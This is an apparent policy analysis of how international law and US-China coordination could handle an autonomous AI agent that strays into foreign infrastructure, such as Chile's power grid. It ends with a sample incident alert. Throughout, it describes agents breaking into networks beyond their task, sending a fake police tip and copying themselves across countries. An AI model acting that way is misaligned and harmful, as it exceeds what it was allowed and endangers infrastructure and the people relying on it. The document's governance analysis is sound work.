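Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues instead that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, which agents make harder to establish. That claim is too strong for attribution, since the articles contain no general requirement of intent. It is more accurate for some of the obligations a state might have breached. For example, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, and an agent that strays into Chile's power grid is not obviously forcing the government to do anything.

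*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) proposes that, where intent is missing, the test should be what effects a state could reasonably have foreseen. Marques's example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems that spread beyond them. After the summer of 2026, a government that gave an agent hacking tools and little supervision could hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. But Marques is writing about AI that states deploy, and the agent in Chile belongs to a private company.

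A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special circumstances, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, set a high standard for control in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, equipped and helped organise against Nicaragua's government. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

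In 1999 the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, "overall control", for armed groups. Neither test would help Chile, because the US government does not direct a break-in at a Chilean grid operator by buying the company's products, subsidising its data centres or testing its models for safety. State ownership would not be enough by itself either, because the law normally treats a company as separate from its owner.

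Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor runs the agent. Suppose the Pentagon had hired the company to run the agent against a foreign target, and the agent had gone on to Chile by itself. Conduct under a state's effective control counts as the state's even if somebody ignored particular instructions, but conduct that is only incidental to an operation and has escaped the state's control does not. Lawyers could disagree about which rule covers an agent that pursued its assigned goal in the wrong country. This gives a government that wants to limit its legal exposure an undesirable incentive to leave its riskiest agents with contractors.

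The United States could also become responsible afterwards by acknowledging the agent's conduct and adopting it as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran and decided to keep the hostages. The United States would probably become responsible in this way if it decided to let the agent continue because the agent's access to the grid had proved useful, but not if it only apologized to Chile.

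Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* therefore concludes that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. In the example, the agent's break-in is not directly attributable to Iceland or the United States.

### What a state knowingly allows

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. The leading case is the ICJ's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines or conspired with whoever did, and the Court never established who laid them. But it held Albania responsible because Albania had known about the minefield and warned nobody. The Court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

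Most of the dispute was about whether Albania knew of the minelaying. The Court refused to infer knowledge from Albania's control of its waters alone. It relied on Albania's close watch over the channel, its behaviour after the explosions, and an experiment in which experts had a blacked-out boat sail past the coast on a moonless night. Observers at a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post saw the boat clearly. The minelayers must have spent more than two hours in the area, at times within about 500 metres of the shore.

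It would be much harder to show that Iceland knew about the agent, because no government monitors what each tenant of a data centre is running. The American company does not know what its agent is doing either, but that does not settle the question, because the duty depends on what the state knows, and a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. But governments usually learn of these events from developers, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. When a developer monitors its agents badly, its government therefore stays ignorant too and can use that as a defence.

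Chile can remove much of that defence by sending Iceland the server addresses, the times of the intrusions and its own records. Once Iceland knows about the intrusions, it must do what it reasonably can to stop them, such as having the police ask the data centre to disconnect one customer. The ICJ also held that a state in Albania's position cannot answer a request for an explanation merely by saying it does not know what happened, and that it may have to say what inquiries it has made. Chile should therefore warn Iceland at once, even with incomplete evidence, and ask specific questions.

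Like Iceland, the United States could stop the agent, because the company's staff can do so from their offices there. According to Just Security, the duty "arguably" covers states where companies develop agents as well as those where they deploy them, and it applies to malfunctions as well as misuse. If so, Chile should send the United States the same warning. American officials might reply that Congress has given them no clear power to order a shutdown, but a state generally cannot use gaps in its own law to justify breaching international law.

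Governments disagree about whether this duty, usually called due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that it does. Britain, New Zealand and Israel have doubted that state practice supports a binding rule for cyber operations. The doubters can point to the voluntary cyberspace norms that UN members agreed on in 2015, which say that states "should not" knowingly allow such use of their territory. Supporters reply that the Corfu Channel rule is general and needs no special version for computers. The supporters seem to have the better legal argument, since nothing in the judgment limits the rule to ships and mines, but Chile cannot make a state accept a duty it denies having.

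Even the supporters mostly have in mind a narrow duty to act against a particular operation once the state knows about it. Environmental law goes further and requires states to take precautions against serious cross-border harm, as the ICJ confirmed in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A similar duty for AI would require governments to make companies monitor and restrain their agents in advance, and a developer's ignorance would then count against the state that had tolerated it. This duty would suit the problem much better, but states have not yet accepted it for AI agents, and those that already resist the narrow duty would presumably resist this one too.

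### Asking, blocking and retaliating

Chile's fastest lawful option is to ask Iceland for help. If Iceland agrees, its police or the data centre can switch off the servers. Iceland could also let Chilean specialists disable the agent remotely, which would be lawful as long as they stayed within the terms of Iceland's consent. If the agent had since moved to Ireland, they would need Ireland's consent as well.

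Chile needs nobody's permission to act on its own territory. It can block traffic from the Icelandic servers, cancel the stolen password and cut the grid's control systems off from other networks.

Countermeasures are acts against another state that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a response to that state's own breach. Chile might, for example, suspend its obligations to Iceland under a trade agreement. The International Law Commission's articles set several conditions:

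- The other state must be responsible for a wrongful act.
- The purpose must be to make that state meet its obligations, such as stopping the breach and repairing the damage.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.
- The measures must be in proportion to the injury, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible.

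The first condition for countermeasures is not met on the first night, because Iceland has breached nothing until it knows about the agent and fails to act. Even then, it is in breach only if the duty of due diligence binds it. The main practical effect of the disagreement about due diligence is that a state that rejects the duty also, in effect, rejects countermeasures against governments that fail to stop a private company's agent.

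The second condition is also hard to meet, because countermeasures are meant to put pressure on a government. Disabling the servers would stop the agent but put little pressure on Iceland's government. Chile would also act at its own risk, because the countermeasure would be unlawful if it turned out that Iceland had not known.

Chile might want a better-equipped ally to act for it. Estonia has said that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support one that is, while France has rejected this for cyber operations. The International Law Commission left open whether such countermeasures are lawful.

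### Could Chile plead necessity?

A state can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation when this was the only way to protect an essential interest. The plea does not require another state to have done anything wrong, so it best fits an agent acting on nobody's behalf. Germany and the Netherlands have accepted in principle that necessity can justify a response to a cyber operation. The table applies the conditions in article 25 to a Chilean operation that remotely disables the Icelandic servers.

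| Condition | Day 1: the agent copies files | Day 2: the agent tests commands that could disconnect substations |
|---|---|---|
| An essential interest is at stake | Yes, the electricity supply | Yes |
| The peril is grave and imminent | Probably not | Probably |
| Disabling the servers is the only way to protect the interest | No | Only if nobody can stop the agent in time and Chile cannot isolate the grid |
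| The operation does not seriously impair another state's essential interests | Depends on who else uses the servers | Depends on who else uses the servers |
| The obligation that Chile breaches does not exclude the plea | Met, if Chile uses no force | Met, if Chile uses no force |
| Chile did not substantially contribute to the situation | Probably met | Probably met |

The plea is most likely to fail on the "only way" condition. A lawful alternative rules out necessity even if it is more expensive or less convenient. If Chile could cut its control systems off from other networks and have staff run the substations by hand for a night, it would have to do that first. Preparing a grid for isolation therefore weakens a country's plea, but also makes the country less likely to need it. Chile would also have to try to reach Iceland and, if it could identify the company, the developer. A record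 of unanswered calls would be important evidence later.

The peril must be real on the evidence reasonably available at the time, and fear that something might happen is not enough. In its 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Chile could not show that harm was certain and inevitable on the first day, when it did not know what the agent would do with the files. Commands aimed at substations are much better evidence, but by then there may be only minutes left to act.

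The Court also rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary had helped cause the situation it complained of. Iceland could try this argument if the Chilean operator had left a factory-set password in place. The argument would probably fail, because the contribution must be substantial and it was the agent that broke in. It would be stronger if Chilean officials had known about the password and ignored it.

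The closest precedent for success is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn off what remained, and no country protested. But the tanker was a wreck at sea that nobody else was using. The Icelandic servers are on another state's territory and may hold other customers' data, so Chile would have to target only the one customer's machines and stop once the danger had passed. It might also have to compensate Icelandic firms for their losses.

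It is unclear whether Chile would need an excuse. France regards another state's unauthorised intrusion into French computer systems as a breach of its sovereignty. Britain doubts that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions, so in its view a brief remote disconnection that coerces nobody may be lawful without an excuse. Chile would be unwise to rely on the British view, because Iceland may not share it.

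The Corfu Channel case also addressed whether an injured state may act on its own in another state's territory. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties. If Chile hacked into the Icelandic servers only to find out who owned the agent, Iceland could cite that ruling.

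Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Necessity might excuse a few of those violations, but it gives no general right to commit them, and each target needs its own justification. The plea of necessity is also weaker if the system can move, because disabling one set of servers may not protect the grid at all when copies are already running in five other countries.

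A defensive agent could reasonably block traffic at Chile's border by itself, but an official should decide whether to act on servers in Iceland. Governments may be tempted to leave that second decision to agents too, because people are slower. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* calls the use of autonomous tools for self-defence, countermeasures or necessity "highly problematic", because they seem unable to recognise the elements of a malicious operation that the law requires a state to establish. The plea of necessity also depends on facts outside the network, such as whether Icelandic authorities are responding to calls.

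### Why self-defence fits poorly

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ judges whether something is an armed attack by its scale and effects. Copying files from a grid operator would clearly not qualify. A long blackout that killed hospital patients might, and Marques argues that the answer should not depend on whether anyone intended the deaths. But when the Court ruled in 2003 on a US claim that Iran had attacked its ships, it did consider intention, by asking whether the incidents had been aimed specifically at the United States.

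The larger difficulty with invoking self-defence is that there is no attacker. In several cases the ICJ has linked self-defence to attacks by states or by armed groups that states sent. The United States and some others claim a wider right to act against terrorists in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Many states reject that claim, and even it assumes a group with hostile plans. Here, the company wants its agent back under control, and the host government would probably help if it knew what was happening.

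The *Caroline* case looks more favourable to Chile. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a private steamer carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American government had not sent the ship, much as Iceland has not sent the agent. Lawyers still quote the American reply, in which the United States demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". But the incident predates the modern ban on force, and Britain's plea was closer to necessity than to self-defence as the Charter defines it.

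Self-defence would also give Chile little of what it needs. It would permit force against a data centre, but Chile only needs some servers switched off, and an attack could kill people and start a conflict with a NATO member.

### Treaties written for criminals

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has about 80 parties, including Chile, Iceland and the United States. Each party must keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, and can ask another party to preserve computer data before it disappears. Chile could use such a request to secure the data centre's logs within hours and could later obtain the customer's name through the convention.

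But preserving evidence does not stop an agent, because a data centre can save the logs and leave the servers running. The convention creates no duty to disconnect them. Its offences, such as illegal access, require intent, and nobody at the American company intended to enter the Chilean grid. A company can also be liable under the convention for poor supervision, but only if that allowed a natural person under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. As with American search warrants, the procedure may work best in the first hours, when officials still have good reason to suspect a human hacker.

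The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. Like the Budapest Convention, it requires contact points around the clock, helps states share electronic evidence and defines illegal access as an intentional act. Its main advantage is that it could cover countries outside the Budapest Convention, such as Russia and China, which have signed it. Human-rights groups fear that governments will use its broad powers to collect evidence against critics.

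Signing does not bind a state to the whole treaty. The UN cybercrime convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. A comparable UN treaty against organised crime, which opened for signature in December 2000, took a little over two and a half years to reach forty ratifications. At the same pace, the cybercrime convention would take effect in the second half of 2028. It would still bind only the states that had ratified it, so Chile would have to check the UN's treaty register before relying on it.

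### Who pays for the damage?

Chile's grid operator could sue the company in an American court, though this is also slow. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an agent "very differently". A victim would probably have to prove negligence, and most of the evidence about how carefully the company supervised its agent would be in the company's files.

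In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability rules confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for AI that operates across many. She proposes alternatives drawn from the law on nuclear energy and environmental harm, such as strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and shared compensation funds. She acknowledges that countries competing over AI have little willingness to adopt them.

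Space law makes states liable for some damage without proof of fault. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space, or whose territory is used for the launch, is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation under the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million Canadian dollars. If states adopted a similar rule for AI agents, Chile could claim against the United States without proving that the American government controlled the company or knew what its agent was doing. The rule would also give the American government a financial reason to find out what companies' agents are doing.

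## How could states coordinate a response?

If an AI system running in an Icelandic data centre causes harm in Chile, Chile's best first step under international law is to call the Icelandic government. The call helps only if an official answers it, even at night, believes it and can get the data centre to act. Governments have set up arrangements for handling such calls about nuclear accidents and epidemics. The United States and China have agreed to build one for AI incidents but have published very little about how it would work.

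### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no major agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. On 20 September, after the summer's break-ins, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, which made it easier to discuss.

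Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own summary of the results, with almost identical passages on AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the two sides agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House version calls the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence". The Chinese version does not define an incident, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House version doesn't either.

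On 10 November, a week before the leaders met again, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That would cover an American company's agent in a Chinese network. It would not clearly cover an agent of unknown origin, although the victim's government would then have the most urgent reason to use the channel.

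Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The next day he announced that they would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about what these were or when negotiations would begin. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA.

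| Subject | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agree to set one up | Bessent: for prompt warnings about serious incidents |
| Dialogue | Both: an exchange of views on risks and benefits | Bessent: also methods of testing models |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | — |
| Contact points | Not named | — |
| Duties after an alert | None | — |
| Human control | China's summary: AI should remain under human control | Bessent: people involved in all military decisions |
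| Joint guardrails | Nothing | Trump: the two countries will have some |

As of early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working. They may have settled some of the open points in private, and they have good reason not to publish telephone numbers. But a secret threshold would be much less useful, because developers and infrastructure operators need to know which events to report to their governments.

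### Who would answer?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* points out that neither government has a single institution with the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security, diplomatic contacts and access to the leadership. This would be a problem even if the two governments trusted each other. In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while at least four Chinese ministries and agencies took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026, the Treasury has mostly spoken for Washington, though it could not analyse an AI agent or have one switched off.

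Each government would do better to name two contacts, one technical and one political, who are both on duty at all hours and both receive every alert. A single contact would probably fail, because a diplomat cannot judge a list of server addresses and an engineer cannot promise that no attack is under way. Alerting both would also leave a record with a second office if the first hesitated to pass on bad news.

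### What other bodies could do in 48 hours

| Body | What it could do in the first 48 hours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber emergency teams | Swap server addresses and malicious files; ask a foreign team to have a host disconnect a machine | They can ask but not order |
| EU crisis network (EU-CyCLONe) | Give 27 governments the same account of events; prepare decisions for ministers | It has no power over developers or hosts |
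| International network of AI safety and security institutes | Compare what members know about a model's abilities and behaviour | No emergency role; China is not a member |
| G7 | Arrange a leaders' call; coordinate orders that each member gives at home | China is not a member |
| United Nations | Find the right contact in another government; convene the Security Council | Five countries have a veto |

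The cyber emergency teams would be the most useful on the first night, because they already do this work. More than 700 response teams, including China's national team, belong to an association called FIRST, so American and Chinese specialists can contact each other without waiting for the new channel. The teams use a common set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. But their cooperation depends on goodwill, and politics can interrupt it. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

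The EU has the most developed system for coordinating responses among its own members. Under NIS2, a national team that learns of a significant incident affecting other member states must inform them. EU-CyCLONe links the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state, and a law in force since 2025 created a reserve of private incident responders that governments can call on. These arrangements would help hospitals in Lyon and Munich recover from disruption caused by the same agent, but would not stop the agent.

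AI safety institutes could offer knowledge of particular models that the cyber teams lack. The UK's institute has tested many leading models and might recognise one by its behaviour, which could narrow the search for its developer. The institutes' international network, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, has about ten members and has run joint tests, including tests of agents. Adding an emergency rota would be cheap, but the institutes would also need permission to share what developers had told them in confidence.

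In April 2024, the G7's finance ministries and central banks rehearsed their response to a large cross-border cyberattack, which gave them some practice at communicating in a crisis. A UN directory launched in May 2024 lists diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents in more than 100 countries, and the secretariat periodically checks that they reply. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance work on a yearly timetable, so they could help states study an incident but are too slow to help manage one.

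### Nuclear accidents: a duty to tell the neighbours

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government warned nobody abroad. Two days later, radioactive particles set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months.

Under the convention, a government must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. It covers private companies as well as state facilities, and a government can report a suspected cause before establishing the actual cause. These terms would also suit AI incidents. An American rule on the same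 model would cover OpenAI's agents without requiring proof that the government had directed them or that the damage was complete.

States have a mixed record of reporting nuclear accidents. Japan was in touch with the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the information came so slowly that the agency's head flew to Tokyo to ask for more. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has reported an accident that would explain the cloud.

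Governments report radioactive releases mostly because they expect others to find out. Wind carries the particles to other countries' instruments, so a government can hide a large release for a few days at most. This incentive is weaker for AI incidents, which a government would have a good chance of concealing. The victim of an AI intrusion may not notice it, as happened at Services Australia in June 2026, and even a victim that does notice may not know which country the agent came from.

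National reporting laws could partly make up for the missing instruments. If a developer has to report an intrusion to its own government within three days, officials can no longer claim they didn't know about it. Dozens of people in the company and the government also know that the report exists, so a government that stays silent risks being exposed. But the laws described earlier rarely cover this kind of incident, and most have no provision for notifying a foreign government.

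### Epidemics: a test that officials can apply at night

The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of SARS, give officials a decision test. They ask four questions about an outbreak:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

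If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification in every case.

This would be easy to adapt. Officials could ask whether an AI incident has done or could do serious harm, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether it has reached computers in another country, and whether other governments are likely to react by blocking services or networks. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified on at least two counts, since the behaviour was unexpected and the agents' access could have led to serious harm. The Medicare breach would also have qualified, because the agent behaved unexpectedly and entered another country's server, even though it did little damage. The fake tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police would not have qualified,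 because it was unexpected but neither serious nor international. A threshold based on deaths or financial losses would not sort these three cases as well.

The regulations also let the WHO ask a government about an outbreak reported by other sources, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. This rule is needed even more for AI than for health, because the country that suffers an intrusion usually learns of it before the country where the developer is based. Chile could ask the United States whether an agent came from an American developer. Even a reply that the United States did not yet know would be useful if officials had asked the large developers to search their logs.

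China's handling of COVID-19 shows the limits of such rules. The WHO found the first reports from Wuhan in public sources on 31 December 2019, asked Beijing for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January. Meanwhile, local police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Local officials feared that their superiors would blame them, and an international deadline did not remove that fear. Employees of an AI company, or of a ministry that has promoted one, could have similar fears.

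Even honest reporting can hurt the country that does it. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and their government promptly told the world. Within days, Britain, the United States and many others had banned travel from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against it. If a government reports a runaway agent, other countries could likewise ban its companies' models. States could promise not to restrict a product merely because its home government had reported an incident. However, the health regulations already require governments to justify restrictions of this kind, and that requirement deterred very few of them in 2021.

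The United States is also unlikely at present to join an AI agreement built around an international organisation. The Trump administration rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations in 2025, and the country left the WHO in January 2026. Two governments could still adopt the regulations' decision test and duty to reply without creating an organisation.

### Military hotlines: will anyone pick up?

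The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried written messages by teleprinter, which left less room for mistranslation than phone calls, and operators tested it around the clock.

In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate the attack, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for an intervention. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sees the same need for reassurance if AI agents get into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect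 from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

A less famous agreement from 1971 comes closer to the AI problem. Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Including "unexplained" incidents is valuable because each government must notify the other before anyone knows the cause. In 2013, the two countries extended their system of crisis messages to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but the system gave the Russian government no reason to change its behaviour.

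Beijing has been a less reliable partner in a crisis. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often withdrawn contact when relations are bad, and Chinese officers may be unable to say anything until the leadership decides on a position. Some Chinese analysts also argue that a dependable hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, which Beijing does not want.

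Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take a more hopeful view of the record. They propose a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which naval and air officers of the two countries discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways. The maritime talks show that officials can keep a dialogue going for decades, but despite their narrow scope, Beijing cancelled them in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

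An AI channel has one advantage over these military lines, which is that the government being called can have a reason to answer. If Washington calls to report that an American agent is inside a Chinese port's network and offers a list of the stolen passwords, Beijing loses by not answering. If Washington instead asks whether a Chinese agent is inside an American power company, the call is more likely to go unanswered, because a reply might amount to a confession. The two governments could start with warnings and add a duty to answer questions once they had some experience. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Routine use would also show each side who answers the phone and how long it takes.

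### Agreeing on the plan beforehand

Chatham House, a London think tank, proposes that governments prepare crisis protocols before an AI emergency. Officials in RAND Europe's exercises asked for much the same. A protocol would settle who calls whom, which events require a first message, what that message contains and what each government will try to do next. Governments can agree on most of this even if they disagree about the politics of AI.

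Such plans often include a shared severity scale. The nuclear industry has used one with seven levels since 1990, and it quickly tells journalists and foreign ministries how bad an accident is. But it is a poor trigger for action because early ratings can be too low. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 the day after the earthquake, raised it to 5 within a week and reached 7, the maximum, only a month after the accident began. An AI incident would be at least as hard to grade on its first day. Governments should therefore use a test like the one for epidemics to decide whether to send an alert. They could describe the incident later, when they know more, using a scale such as the one Stix and colleagues propose.

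Joint exercises would expose practical failures in coordination at little expense. The United States and China could begin by sending a message that reads only "this is a test" and measuring how long a competent person takes to reply. They could then practise responding to an invented incident, such as an AI agent of unknown origin in both countries' hospital networks. Neither government would need to reveal its real defences. A joint exercise would also give participants some experience of how Beijing reacts, which RAND's players could only guess at.

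Coordinated shutdown is the most ambitious proposal, and police forces have already done something like it. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, took over the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into computers. They acted together so that the operators could not move the network from one country to another. In April, German police sent an update that removed Emotet from infected machines around the world. But the investigation had taken nearly two years, and all eight governments were willing to take part. Governments would not have that long to prepare against an AI agent that could copy itself.

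States could shorten the preparation by agreeing on a procedure in advance. Each government would promise to contact the host within, say, six hours of receiving an alert with server addresses and evidence of intrusions. It would then use whatever power its own law provided to have the customer's machines disconnected and the logs preserved, and report back. Nobody would have to obey a foreign order. The promise would be more useful from Germany or Britain than from the United States, where officials would probably still have to persuade a judge.

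The procedure would also have to cover reconnection. If operators in Frankfurt restored their servers while copies of the system were still running in Singapore, the cleaned machines could be infected again. Governments would need to agree on what counts as clean before any of them lifted its restrictions. Agreeing on this standard could be harder than agreeing on the shutdown, because the country that waits longest to reconnect loses the most business.

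### Secrets and cover stories

An alert can reveal information that a government or company would rather keep secret, such as an unreleased model's capabilities or a software flaw that thousands of other organisations have not yet fixed. American officials would worry especially about revealing flaws, because Chinese rules require companies to report newly discovered ones to the authorities within 48 hours, and Western security experts suspect that Chinese intelligence uses them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information.

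A first alert should only need to list the accounts and server addresses the victim has to block, which the sender can share without revealing how the agent was built. If the agent got in through a software flaw, the sender can ask the software's maker to repair it before naming it in a later message. Waiting does not work if the agent is still using the flaw to get in. Disclosing the flaw could then help protect the victim but endanger everyone else who uses the software, and a protocol can at best specify who decides whether to disclose it.

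The harder objection is that the recipient may not believe the message. A government caught spying could blame a runaway agent, so a government that receives an honest alert has good reason to be suspicious. The alert's timing and content can reduce this suspicion, though no wording will remove it. An alert is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it follows an accusation. It is also more credible if it helps the victim remove the intruder, since a spy agency would not normally hand over the passwords it had stolen. The victim can also check parts of the story. If Washington reports that a company stopped its agent at 20.05, the traffic in the Chinese logs should end at about that time.

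An agency could still sacrifice one operation to protect another, so the alert will never be proof. But it can give the recipient enough reason to wait a day before retaliating, and by then the company's logs and the victim's records may show who was responsible. This benefit is modest but valuable when the alternative is to guess, as RAND's players had to.

The US and Chinese governments are also unwilling to accept binding limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's government is much more supportive of global governance in its statements, but it has not offered to let anyone else restrict its developers. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

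An alert system needs no such treaty. The 1963 hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and the two governments agreed to it while they were building more of them. A promise to warn each other is also easier to make than a promise to slow down, because it does not affect who is ahead. However, neither side can enforce it. Each government would send alerts only as long as it thought the warnings it received were worth the embarrassment of reporting its own incidents, and one concealed incident could end the arrangement.

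### A sample alert

Suppose an American developer finds that one of its AI agents has entered the network of a port operator in Ningbo, on China's east coast. The company calls the US government the same evening. The table lists the minimum that US officials would need to tell the Chinese government. All the details are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and reference | US duty officer, with a number to call back and an agreed code to confirm that the message is real; alert 1 |
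| What happened | An AI agent run by a private US company entered a port operator's network in Ningbo without authorisation |
| When | First known access at 02.10 UTC on 3 March; the company noticed at 19.40 |
| Who directed it | No US government body ordered the intrusion or knew of it; the company had given the agent a different task |
| Is it still running? | The company stopped the agent at 20.05; accounts that it created may still work |
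| What it reached | The office network and a server that schedules cargo; no known access to the cranes |
| How to find it | Server addresses, account names and digital fingerprints of the files it left |
| What is not known | Whether programs remain on the port's machines; whether the agent entered other networks in China |
| What the sender asks | Close the listed accounts, keep the logs, and call at once if the activity continues |
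| Next message | Within six hours, even if there is nothing new |

The message does not include a description of the model or of how the agent got in. It includes what the sender does not know, so that a recipient that later finds a second intrusion does not conclude that the first message was a lie. Beijing will most doubt the line on who directed the agent, so American officials should check with their own military and intelligence agencies before sending it. If those agencies are slow to answer, officials should send the rest of the alert first.

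If the victim's government calls first, it can use the same form and leave most of it blank. China would fill in the times, the addresses and what the intruder had reached, and ask whether any American company recognised the activity. Washington could pass those details to the large developers within the hour. They should go to each company's duty staff, not to a general inbox like the one that received OpenAI's warning to Australia.
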